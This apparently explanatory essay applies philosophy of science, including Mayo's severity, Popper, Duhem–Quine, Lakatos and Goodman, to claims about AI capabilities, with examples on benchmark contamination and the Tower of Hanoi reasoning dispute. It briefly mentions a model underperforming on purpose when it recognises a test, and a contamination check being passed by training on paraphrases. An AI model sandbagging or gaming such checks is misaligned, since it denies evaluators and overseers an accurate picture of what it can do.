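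$$\mathrm{SEV}(s>0.80)=\Pr\left(Z<\frac{0.90-0.80}{\sqrt{0.80\times0.20/100}}\right)=\Pr(Z<2.5)\approx0.99$$

The same calculation for other claims gives:

| Claim about the true rate | Severity |
|---|---:|
| Above 80% | 0.99 |
| Above 85% | 0.92 |
| Above 90% | 0.50 |
| Above 95% | 0.01 |

So the score is good evidence for a rate above 80% and fairly good evidence for one above 85%. It is poor evidence for a rate above 90%, because a model with a true rate of exactly 90% would do at least this well about half the time. Mayo wants researchers to report at least one claim that their data do not warrant, and suggests using the claim that the true value is above the observed one. AI companies could easily do this too.

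These figures account only for luck in the choice of questions. Mayo lists other errors that a good test should guard against, including wrongly inferring a substantive claim from a statistical result. If the model had memorised the questions, its true success rate on them would be above 80%, but the claim that it can reason would still not have passed a severe test. In the invented case, a model that had only seen similar problems would score 90% with probability 0.6, so the original test had only a 0.4 probability of detecting this. Using fresh problems raises that probability to 0.9.

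### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts recommend the fresh problems for much the same reason. *Error and Inference* (2011), a review of a book that Mayo edited with the economist Aris Spanos, even asks why a Bayes factor would not achieve the aim of severity just as well as a significance test.

One difference is whether the tester's plan for when to stop collecting data affects the strength of the evidence. A tester who compares two equally good models and checks for a significant difference after every hundred questions, up to a thousand, has about a 19% chance of finding one at some point, although each check alone has a 5% chance. For Mayo, stopping at the first significant difference makes the result weaker evidence. The Bayes factor depends only on the answers the tester obtained, so her plan for stopping does not change it.

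Van Dongen and colleagues accept this and look for severity in the design of the experiment instead. They argue that before collecting data, a Bayesian should choose specific, contrasting hypotheses and check that the test is likely to produce strong evidence and unlikely to mislead. Mayo objects that severity then plays no part in judging the result. Her objection matters for published AI scores because readers seldom know how many versions of a test were run before the one reported. If the published score is the best of twenty, a Bayesian can also allow for that by asking how probable such a best score would be under each claim, but only if someone discloses the number of runs.

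The accounts also treat unlisted explanations differently. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that claim by an infinite ratio. But Mayo points out that it does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%. AI testers make the mistake of ignoring such alternatives if they compare a model only with random guessing. A score of 90% on a multiple-choice test is far more probable if the model reasons than if it guesses, but few people who doubt that models reason think the models are guessing. A Bayesian avoids the error by including memorisation among the rivals, though neither account has a formula for listing them.

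The best-known complaint about Bayesian methods is that prior probabilities are arbitrary. This affects the Bayes factor as well as a reader's initial opinion of the claim. For the 90 correct answers, suppose we compare the hypothesis that the true rate is exactly 80% with an alternative. If the alternative treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the Bayes factor in its favour is about 2.9, which counts as "anecdotal" evidence. If it treats only rates from 80% to 100% as possible, and all of them as equally likely, the factor is about 15, which counts as "strong". Mayo notes that the statistician Robert Kass, who co-wrote a leading paper on Bayes factors, later rejected them because they depend so much on priors even in large samples.

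Van Dongen and colleagues reply that dependence on the prior is a virtue. A prior over possible rates specifies what a hypothesis predicts, and having to write it down makes researchers think about their theory in advance. In the example, the narrower alternative earned more support because it ruled out more, and a score of 60% would have counted heavily against it. This is a good defence of having priors, but it doesn't settle which prior to use when two evaluators disagree. They can at least publish the Bayes factor for several reasonable priors.

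Severity needs no prior, but it does not measure how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 capability claims, of which only five are true, with tests that pass 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. About four true claims and five false ones will pass, so a claim that has passed is slightly more likely to be false than true. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) therefore proposes a severity-like threshold that depends on the prior, so that a less plausible claim has to pass a more demanding test.

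### Testing whether a model remembers the answers

Contamination can produce large gains. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on different data and tested them on six benchmarks. A copy trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%. Another, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 40%, against 21.7% for the clean copy. But a third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. An eleven-point gain alone therefore doesn't show whether a model was trained on more clean data or on the benchmarks themselves.

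Altering the questions helps because memory and reasoning predict different results. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) sets out the logic for models that sometimes give the right answer to a mathematics problem before writing any working:

| Change to the question | If the model recalls the answer | If the model works it out |
|---|---|---|
| A small edit that changes the right answer | It tends to repeat the old answer | It gives the new answer |
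| A paraphrase with the same meaning | It may fail | It still succeeds |

This is close to the check that Harding and Sharadin use for whether a model is trying. It also resembles what the biophysicist John Platt called strong inference, in which any outcome of an experiment counts against one of the competing theories. *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, an essay on experiments in cognitive science, contrasts such experiments with a test of whether an anvil and a feather are equally likely to break a glass. The result would be statistically significant, but it would only refute a hypothesis that nobody believed.

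*MemoReason* (2026) reports an experiment of this sort with nine models. The researchers gave the models documents to reason about, then replaced real entities in the documents with fictitious ones. All nine models did significantly worse on questions whose right answer changed. On questions whose answer stayed the same, results ranged from 6.0 points worse to 1.5 points better, and only three models declined significantly. This is roughly what we would expect if models rely partly on what they remember about the real entities. The drops were moderate, however. On arithmetic questions with changed answers, six models' scores fell significantly, by 4.7 to 7.2 points, and a model could lose that much while still working out most of its answers from the document.

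The results of other alterations are harder to interpret. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Of the eight models tested, the leading ones mostly kept their accuracy, while open-weight models lost up to 54% of theirs on average. Some failures came from trouble reading the scrambled text, which is a real weakness but not a sign of memorisation. Anthropic's Claude refused many of the altered prompts, and a refusal is not evidence of whether it could have solved the problem.

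*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) made a gentler change, adding an irrelevant detail to problems from a graduate economics exam. Accuracy fell by about twelve percentage points, whether or not the model reasoned at length before answering, and models rated the altered problems as slightly easier, if anything. The paper concludes that a headline score is not evidence of robust reasoning. That is fair, but irrelevant details also distract people. The drop would be evidence that the models don't reason at all only if it were larger than the drop we would see in students who understood the economics.

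How much contamination matters also depends on the claim. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each model's results on original and paraphrased questions. The researchers calibrated this measure on 74 models whose training was known (for example, on the test questions, on paraphrases of them, or only on the legitimate training questions), then applied it to 47 publicly released models. They found that contamination raised scores but rarely changed how the models ranked. Contamination may therefore undermine the claim that model A solves 90% of such problems without undermining the claim that model A is better than model B.

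The result of a contamination check can also have rival explanations. *CleanScore* (2026) discusses a measure based on paraphrases that rose by 0.187 when the test had leaked into training and stayed near zero when it had not. When the paraphrased version had leaked instead, the measure fell to −0.091. A developer who trained on paraphrases could therefore pass a check that relied on them. A check that finds no contamination is reassuring only if it would probably have detected any that was there. To measure the chance of detection, *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) planted 200 test questions in a small model's training data, kept 200 others out, and audited both groups. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to build in contamination checks from the start.

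### Methods from animal and infant psychology

Memory is only one rival explanation, and psychologists who study animals and babies have long experience of finding others. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI researchers should copy these psychologists' methods.

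Her classic example is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. He could do it without his trainer present, which ruled out deliberate signals from the trainer, and in 1904 an official inquiry declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, and with questioners whose faces Hans could not see. Hans failed in both conditions. He had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

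A study of infants shows how long this process can take. In 2007, researchers reported that babies who watched a puppet struggle up a hill preferred a puppet that helped it up over one that pushed it down. They had controlled for simpler preferences, such as liking upward motion. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in the hindering scene instead, babies preferred the hinderer. The original researchers criticized the new scenes in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

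Mitchell and her colleagues have applied the same approach to AI. A 2023 paper reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or nearly matched people on four sets of analogy problems. In one set, the task was to say how "pqrs" should change if "abc" changes to "abd". Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote the problems with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

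In a later experiment, accuracy alone would have overestimated how well models grasped simple concepts such as "inside" or "horizontal". The experiment used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that each test one such concept by having the solver work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. When three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Models received the colours as numbers, and some of their rules relied on the size of those numbers, which is irrelevant to the puzzle. The stated rules almost always matched the grids the models produced, right or wrong, so they are some evidence of how the models worked.

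All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but Mitchell's recommendations don't depend on their results. She wants testers to look for other ways a system might have succeeded, vary the test items, study the errors and publish negative findings. A more serious problem is that an AI model may be obsolete within a year, whereas the argument about the puppets has lasted 17. However, testing can go faster with language models than with babies, because a tester can give a model thousands of altered questions in an afternoon.

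### Severity in machine learning

Few published papers apply severity to machine learning. The main one, *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (2023), by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, concerns the claim that image-recognition networks see the way people do. Mayo describes one of their examples in a blog post, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). Researchers trained people and a network to classify objects by how their parts were arranged, and both seemed to succeed. When the researchers swapped the arrangement but kept the parts, people changed their classification and the network did not, because it had learned to classify by the parts.

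In a comment on the post, Bowers adds the example of Centaur, a model of human behaviour that predicted the results of 159 out of 160 psychology experiments better than existing models did. His group gave it a memory test on which people recall about seven digits, and it often recalled 256. This is strong evidence against the claim that Centaur works like a human mind, but not against its ability to remember digits. Severe tests of similarity to humans therefore cannot replace severe tests of capability.

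*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) cites Mayo and Spanos and comes closer to a capability claim. Developers often show a model the errors in its failed program and ask it to try again. To test whether the error information helps, İşcan gave small coding models either real error information or a placebo with the same layout but no useful content. Each condition allowed four attempts at 40 hard cases. Models passed the visible tests in 10 cases with the real information and in 12 with the placebo. A researcher who ran only the real condition might have credited the error messages with all 10 successes. The experiment could not establish that the two conditions were equivalent, so İşcan does not conclude that the messages are useless.

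*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) applies a similar rule to claims that language models resemble brains. If a control, such as random features of the same size, predicts brain activity as well as the language model does, the paper labels the result as explained by the control. None of these works calculates how severely a claim such as "this model can reason" has been tested. That would require the probability that a model without the ability would have passed the test, which depends on which rival explanations are realistic.

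### How much evidence is enough

A ratio of 8 or a severity of 0.92 measures how strong the evidence is, but doesn't show whether it is strong enough to accept the claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. We rightly demand more evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

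Decision theory makes the point exact. Let $p$ be the probability that a model can do a job, $c_1$ the cost of relying on it if it can't, and $c_2$ the cost of rejecting it if it can. Relying on it has the lower expected cost when

$$p>\frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}$$

The results on the fresh problems brought an open-minded reader's confidence in the claim to 89%. That is enough for a user who would lose five times as much by trusting a bad model as by rejecting a good one, since she needs 83% confidence to trust the model. If she would lose twenty times as much, she needs 95%, which requires more evidence. For dangerous capabilities, missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% probability of danger is enough to justify precautions.

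Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to those who will act on them. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey would face different consequences if the vaccine were bad, so no single verdict on the batch could suit both. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. Jeffrey held that having a degree of confidence differs from accepting a hypothesis about it.

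Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 by looking at judgments scientists make before they calculate a probability. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide whether borderline liver slides showed tumours, and experts who re-examined the same slides reached different counts. Counting doubtful cases as tumours raises more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers, so the consequences of each kind of error can bear on the data themselves.

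AI testers face such choices when they decide whether an ambiguous answer is correct or a suspicious run is cheating. Jeffrey's advice still helps if they report the result under each choice, as METR did when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator and a software company can then use different figures. But testers cannot report every combination of choices. Someone who has to approve or refuse a model also still needs a threshold, which neither likelihood ratios nor severity can supply.

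## Falsification: what would refute a capability claim

People who claim that a model can reason seldom say which results would make them withdraw the claim, though they usually say which results convinced them. Karl Popper distinguished science from other kinds of belief by falsifiability, meaning that a hypothesis is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it.

The criterion rests on the fact that observation can refute a general claim but can't prove it. However many black ravens we see, the next one might be white, and one white raven is enough to show that not all ravens are black. A single sighting may be a mistake, so Popper asked for a reproducible effect that other people could test for, as Buchholz and Raidl explain. He did not spell out what makes an effect reproducible, which matters for language models because they may fail a problem on one run and solve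 it on the next.

### The logical form of a capability claim

Whether a test can refute a capability claim depends on how the claim is worded:

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompt, tool or extra training would get the model to do this task | One success | No finite number of failures |
| Nothing would get the model to do this task | No finite number of failures | One success |
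| In a named harness, with a set budget, the model completes at least 80% of tasks of a stated kind | Nothing, strictly, though a large random sample can support it well | Far too few successes in a sample, by a rule the testers set beforehand |

Popper classed bare existence claims, such as "Somewhere there is a white raven", as unfalsifiable, because no incomplete search of the world can refute them. The claim that some elicitation would work has the same form, because testers may always have missed a prompt. Harding and Sharadin's analysis also starts from "some set of background conditions", so a failed test never strictly refutes a capability in their sense.

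An existence claim becomes refutable when somebody limits the search. For example, we can check whether a particular aviary contains a white raven. A developer can likewise make a capability claim refutable by naming the harness, the budget and the kind of task, and saying how often the model will succeed.

Suppose a developer claims that its model, using a named harness and given an hour per task, completes at least 80% of a firm's bookkeeping tasks. Testers draw 100 tasks at random and the model completes 68. If the claim were true, a score that low would occur in less than 1% of samples, but it could still occur. Buchholz and Raidl point out that Popper's scheme does not directly cover claims about probability, because they are not universal statements. The testers therefore have to decide before the test how improbable a result must be for them to reject the claim. Rejecting a claim under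 an agreed rule is weaker than logically disproving it, but good enough for most purposes.

### What a run of failures shows

Testers who look for a dangerous capability often find no successes at all. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, set this to 0.05 and solve for $p$. For 300 attempts,

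$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

so the success rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A success rate below 1% may still be too high, because an attacker who can recognise a success can keep trying. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has a 22% chance of failing all 300 attempts in a test, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success.

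The bound is also weaker if the attempts are not independent. For example, the 300 failures might come from ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. If the model either always solves a given task or never does, the repeated attempts add no information, and the failures show only that it can solve fewer than about 10% of such tasks.

The bound also applies only to the prompts tested. If the testers used 20 prompts 15 times each, the 1% limit applies to the average success rate over those prompts. One of them could work 18% of the time and still have a 5% chance of failing on all 15 attempts. Failure by a skilled and well-funded team makes it less likely that an effective prompt exists, but how much less depends on how likely the team was to find one if it existed.

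### How developers word their conclusions

In August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability defined in its safety framework. In September Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

OpenAI's statement describes OpenAI's evidence more than the model. Taken literally, it is true of almost any model, because no set of tests can rule out that an untried elicitation method would reveal the capability. It becomes informative if OpenAI also says which results would have allowed it to rule the level out. The wording makes more sense as a reason for precautions, since even a small probability of serious danger can justify them. On 1 September OpenAI went further and classified Astra as Critical, which is a positive claim and needs evidence that the model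 has reached that level.

Anthropic's judgement is easier to refute, because a single demonstration that Opus 5.5 can provide the help described in the threshold would be enough. But no number of failed attempts could prove the judgement correct, and any error should be found in testing, before someone builds an actual weapon. The judgement's credibility depends on how hard the testers tried to refute it and whether they had the skills of the people they were worried about.

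### The Duhem–Quine problem

A failed test does not refute a capability claim on its own, because the claim predicts success only in combination with auxiliary assumptions. Write $C$ for the claim, $A$ for those assumptions and $O$ for the result they lead us to expect:

$$(C\wedge A)\rightarrow O,\qquad \neg O\quad\Rightarrow\quad \neg C\vee\neg A$$

If the expected result does not occur, either the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. An astronomer whose observation conflicts with a theory may have found a fault in the theory, in the telescope or in the assumptions about optics she used to interpret the image.

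A model may fail a reasoning test because an auxiliary assumption is false. The problem may have no solution, the answer may exceed the output limit or the marking program may be faulty. The model may also recognise the test or underperform on purpose. People who deny that a model can reason can protect their claim in a similar way, by attributing any success to leaked answers.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

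A paper from Apple in June 2025 led to an argument over exactly these assumptions. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They were worried about contamination in mathematics benchmarks, so they used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n-1$ moves.
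- In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples from models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 at each level of difficulty, and a program checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, versions of the models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better at medium difficulty, but at high difficulty the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of room left. Putting the solution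 method in the prompt hardly helped. They concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Twenty-five failures in 25 attempts put the success rate below about 11%, so bad luck does not explain the collapse. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the collapse as evidence that even the latest reasoning models cannot reason reliably beyond the kinds of problems they were trained on.

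Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the experiment was at fault. His clearest objection concerns the River Crossing puzzle, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The marking program still counted every answer to these cases as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped them but kept their conclusion, because most of the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

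Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a full answer takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for twelve. The answer would first exceed the limit at thirteen disks, but most models collapsed before nine. An earlier version of his reply assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at each step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, but commenters pointed out that models don't do this.

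Lawsen then argued that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. He cited a model that ended its answer "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually came long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks. Stopping early would explain an unfinished list of correct moves, but not a wrong move near the start.

A better explanation for part of the collapse is that small errors accumulate. Lawsen does this calculation for tokens, but it works for moves too. If a model gets each move right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake is:

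| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy can fall sharply even if the model is no worse at any single move. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness caused the drop by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out random word choice as the cause, but a model can make mistakes without randomness.

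However, a constant error rate does not fit all of Shojaee and colleagues' results. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. In River Crossing, it made its first mistake after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so models may have seen few examples in training.

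Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did very well, though he admits he ran too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the test to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. Marcus argues similarly in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the aim was to see how models explore possible solutions unaided. Lawsen's result supports the claim that a model can solve the puzzle if it has a computer to run its code, but has little bearing on whether the model can carry out the steps itself.

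The two sides also mean different things by reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study of similar puzzles, defines reasoning as tracking the state and following the rules over a sequence of steps. By this definition, a model that knows the method but makes a mistake at move 40 has failed to reason. Lawsen would say the model understands the solution and has only failed to write it out. More puzzle results cannot settle that disagreement, so anyone who makes a claim about reasoning needs to define the word.

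### Later tests of the puzzles

If Lawsen is right that long answers were the problem, models should do well when asked for only a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of it taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally but making no progress. There were only ten trials at each size, so even ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, but the result still counts against Lawsen's explanation.

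On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It had little difficulty with a boat for two, even though the Apple team had reported collapse at three pairs with a boat that size. That collapse may therefore reflect the limits of the models the Apple team tested more than those of reasoning models in general.

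A change of harness produced a much larger success with the Tower of Hanoi. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without extended reasoning. Each call to the model covered one move, and the prompt contained the solution method, the current position and the previous move. For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong.

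If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and the system requires a lead of $k$ votes, the chance of completing $s$ steps without error is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

This assumes the errors are independent and the right answer has only one serious alternative. With $p=0.999$, requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of completing all 20 disks from practically zero without voting to about 99.9%.

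The experiment refutes the claim that no system built on a language model can carry out a million dependent steps correctly. It does not refute the Apple team's result, because the harness kept track of the position, supplied the method and corrected mistakes, all of which the Apple team's models had to do alone.

### Can anyone refute a claim of reasoning if the training data are secret?

Successes also depend on auxiliary assumptions, which outsiders often cannot check. In January, Mossel's *The Refutability Gap* (2026) argued that claims of reasoning or scientific discovery by language models do not meet Popper's criterion. The June revision, retitled *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), also argues that models often reproduce other people's ideas without credit.

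Mossel begins with Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be refutable, which he takes to require enough disclosure for others to repeat the work. He then says that the same output is evidence of reasoning or of plagiarism depending on whether the training data contain something nearly identical. Because the main commercial developers do not let outsiders search those data, he concludes that outsiders cannot refute the claim that a model reasoned its way to a result.

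Mossel adds that developers keep updating their models, so even the people who first ran an experiment may be unable to repeat it. Reports of discoveries often leave out the conversation with the model, which might show that a scientist supplied the key idea, and they rarely mention failed attempts. He wants researchers to release the training code, searchable training data, the model itself and the full conversation.

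A claim is refutable if some possible observation would contradict it, even if only a few people can make that observation. If a developer found the supposedly new proof in its training data, the claim that the proof was new would be false. Secret data prevent outsiders from running one important test, but they do not make the claim unfalsifiable. Mossel's step from refutability to disclosure is therefore too quick. Popper does give it some support, since he wanted different people to be able to test the hypothesis that would refute a theory.

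A near-copy in the training data probably doesn't settle the matter either. A model might work out an answer it had already seen, as a student might derive a theorem she once read in a textbook. A model can also reach a right answer by a shortcut even if no copy exists. Searchable data would help, but Mossel himself notes that the same idea may appear in a different form or language, which makes it hard to find.

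His argument is strongest for claims about a particular discovery. If someone says that a model was the first to prove a theorem, we need to know whether the proof already existed and how much help the model had. Outsiders can more easily test a general claim, such as the claim that a model can solve new problems of a certain kind. They can write problems after the model's training has finished, or change the numbers in old ones. Mossel proposes a similar test, which compares how models do on older and newer knowledge.

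He also cites a study in which changing the names or numbers in school mathematics problems made models' performance collapse, and takes this as evidence of retrieval. But the researchers did not need the training data to get that result, so if it counts against the claim that the models reason, that claim can be refuted without the data.

In two of his other examples, neither of which concerns a language model, outsiders also challenged the claims by examining the results. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found new ways to multiply matrices, and other researchers later showed that ordinary search methods could find some of them. In 2023 a study credited another AI system, GNoME, with discovering 2.2 million crystal structures. Chemists objected that many were unstable or were trivial variations on known compounds.

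Mossel's conclusion does not apply to every model even by his standard, since he notes that IBM has released the training data, training procedure and models of its Granite family. A more defensible version of his argument is that secrecy makes some claims about closed models much harder to check, especially claims of new discoveries. That is a good reason to ask for disclosure and to be more cautious about accepting those claims without it.

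### Lakatos and the revision of failed claims

The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists may respond to a failed prediction by changing an auxiliary assumption, but he did not think every such change was good. A good change makes the theory predict something new that turns out to be true, while a bad one only explains away the failure. This distinction limits how far people can use the Duhem–Quine problem to defend a claim.

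In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where to look. They found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction, and some astronomers proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain it. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

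Lawsen's second explanation was reasonable to try because it predicted that models would do well if they could answer in short stages. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this on one model, and the prediction failed. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles, but their reply said that the puzzle's structure changes at six pairs, not that the puzzles were impossible. But they did run new experiments that could have gone against them, such as giving models the solution method for Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle.

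The account in which small errors accumulate has done best by Lakatos's standard. Meyerson and colleagues measured how often models got single moves wrong, calculated how many votes a million moves would need, and then ran the whole puzzle successfully. They also stated that voting should fail if any wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such a failure in the Checkers Jumping puzzle. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the solution method and asked it for one move at a time. It got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way, so taking more votes on those moves only reinforced the mistake. With 13 checkers on each side, the voting method never completed the puzzle.

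Pushkin and Abbé suspected that the model lacked the context to detect its errors. When the votes on a move were split, they had the model predict the next eight moves from the current position and from the previous one, then combined the predictions. The success rate with 13 checkers a side rose from zero to 76%. Different models also struggled with largely different moves, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the particular model than from the puzzle.

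The same standard applies to everyday arguments about test scores. Someone who blames a failure on a bad prompt should supply a better one and predict how well the model will do with it on new problems. Someone who attributes a success to memorised answers should predict how far the score will drop when the numbers in the problems change. If the prediction fails and its proponent just revises the explanation, others have good reason to stop accepting it.

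## From tested tasks to untested ones

Even when testers try hard to refute a capability claim and fail, they have checked it only on the tasks they included. People who rely on the claim usually have other tasks in mind. An inference from tested cases to untested ones is called a projection. Error bounds support a projection if the new cases come from the same population as the tested ones, but if the new cases come from a different population, the same results may fit several incompatible predictions.

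### Goodman's problem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

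Whether a word's definition has to mention a date depends on the language one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to rule it out. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before 2030, otherwise green) would need the date to define "green". Goodman's own solution was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions. Other philosophers rely more on background knowledge. We know roughly why emeralds are green, and the reason has nothing to do with when somebody first looks at them.

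*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies the problem to AI testing. Suppose a model does very well on a legal benchmark that supplies the relevant texts with each question. The model may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering legal questions when it has the text in front of it. Both descriptions fit every question it passed, but they lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks for live research, where the model has to find the current law, work out which cases are binding and cite them.

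More questions of the same kind do not help decide between the two descriptions. A model is about as likely to pass each question under one description as under the other, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1 however many questions the testers add. Unlike "grue", the narrow description is not far-fetched. We readily project "good at legal reasoning" from a law student's exam results because we have long experience of what such students can go on to do, but our experience with AI models is short.

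Reynolds does not think entrenchment or any other single criterion settles which projections are sound. He lists four kinds of evidence that can support one: samples from the new cases, deliberate changes to features that might matter, background knowledge about which differences are important, and repetition with new systems, sites or periods. In the legal case, a few dozen live research requests would be more useful than another thousand benchmark questions.

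### Two sound studies that do not connect

A buyer rarely relies on a single projection. She may reason from a benchmark score to the quality of a product's drafts, then to the quality of the work after a person has checked it. Reynolds's main argument is that good evidence for each step is not enough:

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1)\wedge\mathrm{Warr}(C_2)\not\Rightarrow\mathrm{Warr}(C_2\circ C_1)$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences, $\mathrm{Warr}$ means that the evidence is sufficient for the intended use, and $C_2\circ C_1$ is the inference that runs through both. The chain can break because the second study may not start where the first one ended. Reynolds compares them on five points:

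| | Benchmark study | Study at a law firm |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model | The model plus a legal database, instructions and a lawyer's review |
| Population | New questions written to the same templates | Research requests from the firm's files |
| Conditions | Fixed prompt, texts supplied | The firm's search settings and review procedure |
| Outcome | Correct answer | Defect left in the final memo |
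| Period | Date of the test | The next six months |

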